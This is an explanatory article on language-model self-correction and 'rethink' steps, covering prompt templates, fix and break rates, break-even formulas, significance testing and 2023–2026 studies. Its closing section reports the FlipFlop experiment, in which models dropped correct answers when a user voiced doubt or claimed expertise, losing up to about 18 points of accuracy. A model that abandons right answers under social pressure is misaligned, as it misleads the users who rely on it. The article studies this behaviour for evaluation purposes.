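# Asking language models to rethink before they answer: templates, gains and fair comparison

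## What does it mean for a language model to revise before it commits?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the response. Each step uses the context, which consists of the question, any instructions around it, and whatever the model has written so far. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers who use the Claude models, counts the unfinished response as part of the context.

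A language model revises an answer by writing a new one after it. The old answer stays in the text unless outside software removes it, and it continues to influence what the model writes next, which can help or hurt. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, cites earlier work in which models that had made a false statement tended to continue in line with it.

An answer is "committed" only by convention. If a grading program takes the last number in the output as the answer, every earlier number is scratch work, but if it takes the first, everything after that number is commentary. The convention usually comes from a template, which is the fixed text and output format around a question in a prompt or in training. The template sets the order of reasoning, checking and answering.

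In the simplest template, direct answering, the model gives its final answer with no written reasoning before it. In a chain of thought, the model first writes out reasoning, which joins the context and can inform the answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares this to a person working on a notepad. The paper tested a version of GPT-3 that normally replied in a phrase on 150 short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. The model got 5% right and gave the tempting answer 80% of the time. When the prompt included a line telling it to use algebra, it wrote out steps every time, gave the tempting answer 29% of the time and got 28% right. Many of the remaining answers were wrong in some new way because the algebra was bad. Written steps help when the model can't already produce the answer without them. These scores are dated, and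 even at the time GPT-4 got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer and no explanation.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) contrast this with an ordinary chain of thought, which tends to follow one approach to the end without checking it. DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, typically restates the problem, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders, often several times, with openings like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before settling on a final answer.

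A rethink step is the part of a template where the model re-examines an answer it has already produced and may change it. Whether an output contains a rethink step depends on the format.

### One question, four formats

Hagendorff and colleagues used puzzles like this one: a notebook and a pen cost 2.60 dollars together, and the notebook costs 2 dollars more than the pen. How much does the pen cost? The tempting answer is 60 cents, from subtracting 2 dollars from 2.60, but the right answer is 30 cents. The outputs below are made-up examples.

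With an answer-only template, the whole output might be:

> 60 cents.

Here the model writes only an answer, and the grader scores it. A good model may well write "30 cents" instead, but if it doesn't, it can't revise its answer in this format.

With a think-then-answer template:

> If the pen costs p, the notebook costs p + 2, so together they cost 2p + 2 = 2.60, and p = 0.30.
>
> Answer: 30 cents.

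The grader scores only the line marked as the answer, which the model writes with all of its working in view. DeepSeek used a template of this kind to train R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. The working might equally have started with 60 cents and changed to 30 after the total came out wrong. That would be revision, but the 60 cents would be an interim answer inside the reasoning, so the grader would not score it. Revision is therefore hard to measure in think-then-answer, because the template does not require an initial answer.

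An answer-think-answer template does ask for one:

> 60 cents.
>
> If the pen costs 0.60, the notebook costs 2.60 and the total is 3.20, which is too much. With p for the pen, 2p + 2 = 2.60, so p = 0.30.
>
> 30 cents.

When the model starts to reconsider, it can see the question and its own first answer, which it gave without reasoning. The grader normally scores the second answer. But in the video question-answering system from *VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026), software outside the model accepts the first answer as final and stops the model there if the model gave that answer a probability above a set threshold. Otherwise, the first answer is treated as a draft.

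The last format uses a rethinking trigger, a short text that software inserts to make the model continue:

> The notebook costs 2 dollars more, and 2.60 − 2 = 0.60. The pen costs 60 cents.
>
> Wait, does it seem right?
>
> If the pen costs 0.60, the notebook costs 2.60 and the total is 3.20, which is too much. 2p + 2 = 2.60 gives p = 0.30. The pen costs 30 cents.

The middle line appears as part of the model's response, although the model did not choose to write it. *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used this wording as one of three triggers in training a model to answer questions about images. When it revises, the model can see the question, its first line of reasoning, its first answer and the trigger. The grader should score the answer that follows the trigger.

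Trigger formats differ in where the software intervenes. Wang and colleagues add the trigger after a complete response. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues add it earlier. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software suppresses the end marker and puts "Wait" in its place. In their example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" it counts again, finds three, and gives 3 as its only formal answer. An experiment in *Budget Internalization* (2026) lets the model finish, then deletes its final answer and the end-of-reasoning marker and adds "Wait" to the remaining reasoning. The model's context no longer contains the final answer, only the reasoning that led to it, which will often include the same number.

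All four illustrations except answer-only end with the correct answer, but the formats don't guarantee this. A model can also start with the correct answer of 30 cents and change it to 60. A fair evaluation of a rethink step therefore has to include the correct answers it breaks as well as the wrong ones it fixes.

### How training uses the scored answer

The choice of which text to score matters in training as well as in testing. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model attempts a question several times, a program compares each answer with the known one and gives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the successful ones become more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, judges each response against the others to the same question, where older methods needed a second model to estimate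 how good a response was. The resulting score, called the advantage, is:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers the pen question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training, a problem that Wang and colleagues encountered as their model improved.

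In this basic form, the advantage applies to the whole response. If the grader checks only the last answer, a response that changes its answer from 60 cents to 30 gets the same reward as one that answered 30 cents from the start.

### One response or several turns

All four formats keep the revision inside a single response. The other common arrangement spreads it over several turns of a conversation, in which the model answers, a user or a program sends a message asking it to check, and the model answers again. The two arrangements differ in how the context presents the earlier answer and in how much of the earlier reasoning remains.

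Tsui tested how much the presentation matters by planting the same error in two places. In the pen example, one version would start the model's own response with "60 cents", and the other would put the claim that the pen costs 60 cents in the user's message. To calculate what Tsui calls the "blind spot", divide the model's accuracy when the error is in its own response by its accuracy when the error is in the user's message, then subtract the result from 1. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means the models recovered from an error in their own text only about a third as often as from the same error in the user's message. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this gap, since the models could correct the error when it came from the user. Adding "Wait" after the planted error removed 89.3% of the gap on average, without any new turn.

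These results don't make a general case for moving revision into a new turn. Tsui planted most of the errors, many of them in very easy questions. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. As Tsui acknowledges, the design also changes both who appears to have made the error and whether a new turn has begun. Neither of Tsui's conditions quite matches an ordinary second turn, in which the earlier answer is still labeled as the model's own.

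Within one response, the model can see everything it has written, but what it can still see in later turns depends on the provider's software. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which the questions and answers carry over to the next turn but the reasoning does not. Anthropic's older models also drop earlier reasoning, while its newer ones keep it by default. For the most recent Claude models, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the model can build on earlier reasoning if the programmer's code sends it back unchanged, and that the software drops this reasoning when a conversation switches between certain models.

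A user who asks "are you sure?" about the pen may therefore be asking a model whose context contains its answer, "60 cents", but not the reasoning that led to it. The model can solve the problem again and compare answers, but it can't find the faulty subtraction because that step is no longer in its context. Some systems drop the reasoning on purpose. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) extracts the final answer from each round of work and passes only that answer and the question to the next round.

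### With new evidence or without it

Tang and colleagues' system can also run code and search the web between answers, so it can revise using information it didn't have before. A model that changes 60 cents to 30 after a calculator returns a total of 3.20 has new information, unlike one that makes the same change after re-reading its own text. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the term intrinsic self-correction for revision by the same model with the same information, as distinct from revision that draws on outside tools, retrieved documents, human feedback or the correct answer.

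The boundary is less clear than the definition suggests. In *ReTeach* (2026), a training method, a model diagnoses a failed attempt in writing and then solves the problem again, without ever seeing a reference solution. But the method uses this prompt on attempts that have already failed, and knowing that an answer is wrong helps a lot, particularly when there are only a few plausible answers. Even "are you sure?" is a borderline case. It contains no fact about pens or notebooks, but a model may well treat it as a hint that something is wrong, and a test that sends the question only after wrong answers would make that hint reliable.

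### The same words for different procedures

The literature has no settled names for this kind of revision. *ScRPO* (2025) treats "self-correction", "self-reflection" and "introspection" as synonyms, while Kamoi and colleagues found "self-correction" used for everything from a model refining its own response unaided to systems with outside tools. In *ReTeach*, "reflection" means the written diagnosis that comes before the new attempt. The discussion below therefore describes each method by what the model wrote first, what information it had when it reconsidered, and which answer counted.

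"Rethink" is the loosest of these words. Wang and colleagues use it to mean continuing after a trigger with the whole first attempt still in context, while Tang and colleagues use it to mean a new round that starts from the extracted answer. RoCo-Rethink, a method in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), finds the reasoning step with the lowest confidence score, keeps the text before it and has the model write the rest again. In the pen example, it might delete the line "2.60 − 2 = 0.60" and everything after it, so the model would rewrite without the mistake in its context. The wrong answer then can't influence the new attempt, but the model can still make the same mistake again. In one of the paper's own examples, the new text repeats the old and the answer stays wrong.

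*Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) revises a plan rather than text. The plan is a hidden list of numbers that guides the model as it writes out its reasoning. The procedure adjusts these numbers to fit the reasoning better, and the model then writes again from the adjusted plan.

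## How can one tell whether a rethink step helped?

One method of evaluation works for most of the procedures that papers call rethinking. It needs an initial and a final answer to every question, and a grader that marks both by the same rule. Each question then has one of four outcomes:

- Right to right: the model keeps a right answer.
- Wrong to right: a fix.
- Right to wrong: a break.
- Wrong to wrong: the model keeps a wrong answer or swaps it for another wrong one.

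Only fixes and breaks change accuracy, so the reflection gain (final-answer accuracy minus initial-answer accuracy) equals the number of fixes minus the number of breaks, divided by the number of questions.

Final accuracy alone doesn't show whether a rethink step helped, and comparing it with initial accuracy gives only the net change, which is the number of wrong answers fixed minus the number of right answers broken. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models answer questions and then revise their answers without new information. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. It fixed 381 answers but broke 44, nearly a fifth of those it had right. A small net change can also result from different patterns of revision. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after, because the procedure kept the initial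 answer almost every time, often by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 after fixing 27 and breaking 31.

Many papers publish only the total number of right answers before and after the rethink. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) works out what a reader can recover from these totals, using a result by Huang and colleagues (2024). When they asked GPT-4 to correct itself without feedback, its score fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183, so it must have made eight more breaks (right answers turned wrong) than fixes (wrong answers turned right). Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 made between 0 and 9 fixes and between 8 and 17 breaks, and its fix rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. In another version of the experiment, GPT-4 revised only answers already known to be wrong, and its score rose to 195. It could not break any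 right answers, so it made exactly four fixes.

### The break-even point

Let a be the initial accuracy, r the fix rate (the share of wrong initial answers that the model fixes) and d the break rate (the share of right ones that it breaks). The final right answers come from two places. Some were right already and survived, which is a(1 − d) of all questions. Others were wrong and got fixed, which is (1 − a)r. Adding the two gives:

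final accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r = r + (1 − r − d)a

Subtracting a gives:

reflection gain = r − (r + d)a

The gain is positive only if a is below the break-even point, r/(r + d). *Confident First, Reflective Second* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formulas for a system that answers questions about videos. The formulas follow from counting right and wrong answers, so they hold exactly for any set of questions whose answers are scored both before and after the rethink.

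Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with r = 0.2 and d = 0.1:

| Outcome | Initial accuracy 60% | Initial accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 540 | 720 |
| Wrong to right (fix) | 80 | 40 |
| Right to wrong (break) | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong to wrong | 320 | 160 |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 76% |

A model that fixes 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones breaks even at an initial accuracy of 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. It gains 2 points if it starts at 60% but loses 4 if it starts at 80%, where it has four right answers to break for every wrong one to fix. Reitich calculates that for rethinking to help, the fix rate must be more than 3 times the break rate at 75% initial accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and breaks 6% of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one.

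In Zhang's tests on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rethinking lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised Olmo-3.1-32B's by 1.7, even though Llama fixed 35.0% of its errors and Olmo only 20.7%. Llama also changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, fixes and new errors cancel out at a starting accuracy of about 87%, and Llama started at 89%. Olmo changed only 1.4% of its right answers, so its break-even point was about 94%, and it started at 86%.

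A model's fix rate and break rate depend on the prompt and the questions. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several prompts on Llama3-8B, which started at 71.0% on GSM8K. When the prompt simply asked the question again, the model fixed 44.9% of its errors and broke 8.3% of its right answers, for a break-even point of 84%. A prompt that encouraged the model to find errors raised the fix rate only to 47.9%, but raised the break rate to 22.3%. The break-even point fell to 68%, so by the formula a gain of 7 points became a loss of about 2.

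It's also risky to measure r and d on one model and apply them to a more accurate one. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix, in which case r would fall as a rises. The measurements by Yang and colleagues only partly support this. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6% and fixed 23.9% of its errors, and Qwen2.5-72B started at 95.7% and fixed 7.5%. Both rates are well below Llama3-8B's, but Llama3-70B started at 90.7% and fixed 48.1%.

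### Repeated rounds

If a model revises again and again at the same rates, the final accuracy of one round becomes the initial accuracy of the next:

new accuracy = r + (1 − r − d) × old accuracy

With r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the break-even accuracy r/(r + d) is about 67%, and each round reduces the distance to it by 30%. Over three rounds, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 62%, 63.4% and 64.4%, while accuracy that starts at 80% falls to 76%, 73.2% and 71.2%. At break-even, the model still makes about 67 fixes and 67 breaks per round in 1,000 questions, but they cancel.

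Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this curve and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They estimated the rates from a single round, used them to predict accuracy over the next several, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. In each round the model saw only its latest answer. For Llama3-8B the predictions were close and the rates stayed nearly constant. When the researchers supplied initial answers with accuracies ranging from 0% to 100%, the model reached about the same final accuracy each time.

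One measured round can therefore indicate whether more rounds are worth running. If a reliable outside check prevents all breaks, then d = 0 and the limit is 100%. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng (2026) independently put the same two rates into a Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The doubtful assumption is that all wrong answers are equally fixable. Suppose that, of the 400 wrong answers in the example, the model has an 80% chance of fixing each of 100 and no chance of fixing the other 300. The fix rate in the first round is 20%, as before. That round fixes 80 answers, so only 20 of the remaining 320 can still be fixed. Leaving aside newly broken answers, the second round fixes 16 of the 320, or 5%. The rate falls even though no question became harder, because the first round fixed most of the fixable answers.

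A similar pattern occurs in programming. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, three models repeatedly tried to repair their own programs in response to feedback, and 53% of the total improvement came at the first attempt. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another initial attempt at the same task had passed. In about 38% of the runs that never recovered, the model wrote the same wrong program for ten attempts. Showing the model the full history raised that share to about 49%.

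Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found that rates can also depend on where a run began. They had small models look for bugs in contest programs repeatedly, without telling them about earlier edits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time and always chose the most probable token, it repaired wrong programs at a rate of 6.2% per round in runs that began with a right program, but only 2.3% in runs that began with a wrong one. The break rates were 29.3% and 26.1%. Put into the formula, these rates give limits of about 17% and 8%. If the rates were constant, the limit shouldn't depend on the starting point. When the model rewrote the whole file instead, the repair rate was higher in runs that began with a wrong program. Some runs never settled because the model kept adding and removing the same changes, and a few of these cycles alternated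 between a right program and a wrong one.

Break rates can also change from round to round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in open-ended answers, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, while breaks increased with further revisions. On multiple-choice questions, models rarely changed their wrong answers at any stage. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models became worse at recognizing right answers over successive iterations, so right answers stayed in the loop, where a later revision could break them.

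Reitich tested how well rates from separate steps combine. Mistral answered a problem, then answered again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 checked the second answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich multiplied the rates of the two steps to predict final accuracy on new problems. With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was off by 12 points on pairs of equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. Anyone using one round to forecast several should therefore measure the rates separately for easy and hard questions, if there are enough of each.

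### Is the gain larger than chance?

In the 1,000-question example, the rethink step raised accuracy by 2 points from an initial 60%. A different sample of questions might have shown no gain or a loss. To judge how likely that is, an evaluator should score each initial answer and the model's revision of that same answer.

Comparing initial and final answers to the same questions removes a lot of noise. If the evaluator tested initial answers on one set of 1,000 questions and final answers on another, one set might happen to be easier. The standard error of the difference (how much it would typically vary by chance) would then be about 2.2 points, which is larger than the gain itself. With the same questions for both, it is about 1.2 points.

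McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired right-or-wrong results. It ignores the questions where both answers are right or both are wrong, because they carry no information about a difference. As *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains, the test treats the remaining questions like coin flips. If the rethink step has no net effect, each changed result is equally likely to be a fix or a break. The version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), applied to fixes and breaks, is:

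χ² = (|fixes − breaks| − 1)² / (fixes + breaks)

For 80 fixes and 60 breaks, this is 19²/140, or 2.58. The cut-off for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, so the 2-point gain is not significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. With 140 changed results, a significant gain would need at least 83 fixes against 57 breaks. The step may still help, since the data are compatible with anything from a very small loss to a gain of about 4 points. At the same rates of fixes and breaks, an evaluator would need nearly 3,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The loss at 80% initial accuracy is much clearer, with 40 fixes against 80 breaks giving 12.7.

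The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the number of fixes and breaks. Twenty fixes and no breaks would also add 2 points, but chance would produce a result that lopsided only about twice in a million tries. With so few changed results, it's better to calculate the coin-flip probability exactly. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this when fewer than 25 results change.

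Whether GPT-4's fall from 191 to 183 is significant therefore depends on the unpublished counts. If it made no fixes and eight breaks, the exact test gives a probability of 0.8%, and the loss is significant. With nine fixes and 17 breaks, the formula gives 1.88, and the loss isn't significant. The loss is significant at the 5% level only if GPT-4 made two fixes or fewer, and we can't tell from the published totals whether it did.

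Repeated attempts at the same question don't count as separate questions in this test, because they tend to succeed or fail together. With eight attempts at each of 125 questions, applying the plain formula to all 1,000 pairs would overstate the evidence.

### When the initial answer is hard to find

All of this depends on knowing the initial answer, which is easy when the format marks it. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) trained models to put the initial answer, the critique and the revised answer in separate tags, so a program can read and score each one.

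When an ordinary reasoning model thinks at length, the evaluator has to decide what counts as an answer. A line such as "could it be 60 cents?" may be a draft answer or a guess that the model never accepted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used another language model to find every line that reached a candidate answer, and treated the first candidate as the initial answer. Human checkers reviewed 426 candidates and judged 94% of them correctly extracted, and changing the extracting model or its prompt made little difference to where the first candidates appeared. Even so, a 6% error rate could distort the count of fixes if fixes are rarer than that. For example, if the extractor misses an early wrong answer and picks up the right one that replaced it, the fix isn't counted.

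The number of fixes and breaks also depends on which answers are compared. Kang and colleagues compared each candidate with the next. If a model answers the pen question with 30 cents, which is right, then 60, then 30 again, this method gives one break and one fix. Comparing only the first answer with the last gives neither, because the answer was right each time. Both methods are legitimate, but only the first-to-last comparison gives the r and d in the formulas for initial and final accuracy.

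Even when the format separates the initial answer from the revision, a length limit can force the initial answer before the model has finished reasoning. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, software stopped the reasoning at 1,024 tokens and then prompted the model for a final answer. The model hit this limit on 650 of the 1,319 initial attempts and on 546 of the revisions. In some of its 27 fixes, it may therefore have finished an interrupted calculation rather than found a mistake.

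## Do prompts that ask a model to check and revise work without extra training?

The easiest way to add a rethink step is to ask for one. In 2023 several research groups published prompts that tell an ordinary model to check and improve its answer, without changing the model. These prompts help with writing tasks, where a draft can be better or worse in many ways. On questions with one right answer, they usually produce a small gain or a loss, unless something outside the model shows which answers need revising. The main exceptions are prompts that tell the model to return to the question instead of looking for faults in its answer.

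### Four designs from 2023

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model and three prompts. The model writes a draft, then writes feedback on it, then rewrites the draft using the feedback. The program repeats the last two steps up to four times, stopping early if the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough, such as a high score. Each prompt includes worked examples, which show the model how to name a specific fault and a remedy. For example, given code that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model points out that the loop is slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2. The model can see all its earlier drafts and feedback when it rewrites.

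Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a plainer sequence of prompts in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, the source of the GPT-4 scores of 191 and 183 discussed above. They mostly followed the wording of earlier work. After the model answers, the next message is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The message after that is "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer."

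In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 had to calculate the cost of gift bags for a party. The host had invited 16 friends and needed 0.75 bags for each, because a quarter of them wouldn't come, and each bag cost 2 dollars. GPT-3.5 counted the absences twice, by subtracting the missing guests and then multiplying by 0.75, and got 18 dollars. After the review it got the right answer, 24 dollars. In another example, it correctly calculated that a month of yogurt costs 75 dollars, but when told to find problems, it reported a mistake in its calculation.

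Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a judge. The model attempts the task, and the judge checks whether it succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again with the reflection in its context. The judge can be the model itself, a signal from the task environment, or a program that compares the answer with the correct one. The choice of judge matters more than the reflection prompt.

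The fourth design looks for mismatches between the question and the solution. In *RCoT* ("reversing chain-of-thought"; Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the model first reconstructs the question from its own solution. It then breaks the original and reconstructed questions into lists of conditions and checks whether each condition on one list follows from the other. It also compares what the two questions ask for. If it finds a mismatch, it receives a prompt that says the solution is wrong, lists the mismatches and asks for a revision. Otherwise the first answer stands.

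One faulty solution to the pen puzzle is "2.60 − 2 = 0.60, so the pen costs 60 cents." A model working backward from this might write that a notebook and a pen cost 2.60 dollars together and that the notebook costs 2 dollars. In the original puzzle, the notebook costs 2 dollars *more than the pen*. That condition doesn't follow from the reconstructed version, so comparing the two should reveal the mismatch.

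### Large gains in writing, almost none in math

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks. These are their scores for ChatGPT and GPT-4:

| Task | ChatGPT, first draft | ChatGPT, revised | GPT-4, first draft | GPT-4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 23.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 36.0 |
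| Making code readable | 27.7 | 63.1 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | 44.0 | 67.0 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Grade-school math | 74.8 | 75.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The math scores are the percentage of problems solved, and the concept scores are the percentage of required concepts that the text includes. The dialogue scores are the shares of head-to-head comparisons that each version won, so they add up to 100. The rise from 25.4 to 74.6 means that judges preferred the revised reply about three times as often as the first one, not that the share of acceptable replies tripled.

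Math gained so little because ChatGPT's feedback missed most of the errors. The feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions, although about 25% of them were wrong. Since ChatGPT criticized at most 6% of the solutions, it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the model could often correct them, and the gain on math rose to 5 points or more.

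In writing tasks, a model can more easily detect problems, such as a missing required word or a reply that gives no information about table tennis to someone who wants to learn it. Many outputs are also acceptable, so a rewrite doesn't have to match a single correct answer. However, part of the gain on required concepts arises because the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them.

Specific feedback helped, but some of the improvement came without it. With ChatGPT, the share of programs made faster rose from 23.9% to 24.8% when the model rewrote its code with no feedback, to 26.0% with generic feedback such as "improve the efficiency of the code," and to 27.5% with the full method's specific feedback. Generic feedback gave more than half of the gain. In sentiment reversal, by contrast, the score was zero with no feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 43.2 with specific feedback.

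More than half of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over three models, the score for required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

### Who decides which answers to revise?

Huang and colleagues took up methods with published gains on reasoning questions, including Reflexion, and asked where the gains came from. In the original experiments, a program compared each answer with the known one and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with this stopping rule, and again without it:

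| Model and test | First answer | Stops when right | One round, no stopping rule | Two rounds, no stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
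| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. Every score rose with the stopping rule, but without it none rose and nearly all fell.

Such a rule makes breaks impossible and also rewards guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. A program that picked at random among the untried options would find the right one within two tries half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with its reviews. For GPT-4, random picking would give 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached, probably because GPT-4 tended to keep its first answer. A gain under this rule is therefore weak evidence that the model found its mistakes.

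The largest drop in the table is in GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score, which fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often seem somewhat relevant, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it to pick another one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

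These results are from 2023 and are about reasoning. The paper acknowledges that models may be better at judging the style or safety of a response than at finding errors in their own reasoning. The results also don't show that revision is useless when a real check exists. Unit tests, for example, can show a model which of its programs fail without giving it a correct one. For a math question with an unknown answer, there may be no such check.

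### Does neutral wording fix the problem?

A prompt that says "find problems" implies that there are some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that this wording caused much of the damage, along with randomness in the models' word choice. They instead asked the model to "verify whether the response above provides the most appropriate answer" and then answer the original question again. In their example, GPT-3.5 first answered that a snake in tall grass would be in a field. When told to "find problems," it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest," but it kept "field" when given the neutral prompt.

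The argument about randomness concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, a model would approve its answer with probability α. At temperature T, the probability becomes:

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T))

If α is 0.7, the model approves its answer 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% at 0.5, and always at zero. Setting the temperature to zero removes random changes in the verdict, but if the more probable verdict is wrong, the model will give it every time.

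Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of prompt at zero temperature on six sets of questions. Their averages were:

| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |

So wording matters a lot, and they are right that the average change can be positive. But neutral wording mainly keeps revision from making answers worse. The gains over the first answer are between 0.6 and 1.1 points, and they require three calls to the model instead of one. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA is one extra right answer in 1,221 questions.

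Temperature explains less, because the losses in the middle column occurred at zero temperature, as did some in the earlier paper. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at zero temperature with a feedback prompt that begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect." Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round. With the prompt "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation," it fell only to 58.0%, and GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. A second round with this milder prompt lowered Llama 2 to 41.5%. Liu and colleagues would object that the word "correct" is itself a hint, and their tests partly support this. A prompt that mentioned both possibilities lowered the average for three of their four models, though by much less than "find problems" did.

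The reported gains for the Qwen 2.5 models are much larger but deserve some suspicion. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, and even the "find problems" prompt lifted it to 86.2%. But the 3-billion version started at 85.2%. A larger model scoring so far below a smaller one on easy math suggests trouble with the first prompt or the answer format, which any second attempt might have fixed.

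A smaller experiment in the same paper compared two ways to lay out a check. GPT-3.5 first answered CommonSenseQA without written reasoning and got 75.4%. When its check gave the verdict before the reasons, accuracy fell to 74.8%. When the reasons came first, accuracy rose to 75.9%, the same as when the model reasoned before its first answer and did no check. Each change amounts to only about seven questions, but the results fit the fact that reasons can inform a verdict only if they come before it. A check that adds reasoning to an unreasoned answer may also just supply the chain of thought that the first prompt left out.

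### What happens when a user expresses doubt?

Many people ask a model to check its work just by writing "Are you sure?" Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, measured the effect in their FlipFlop experiment. A model first does a classification task, such as answering a multiple-choice science question or judging whether an argument is valid. A simulated user then challenges every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge gives no information about which answers are wrong. The model confirms or changes its answer, and if its reply is unclear, the user asks for a final one.

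Across ten models, seven tasks and 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The wording made a large difference:

| Challenge | Share of answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | −8.1 |
| A claim to have a PhD in linguistics, with "I don't think so" | 47.0% | −17.9 |
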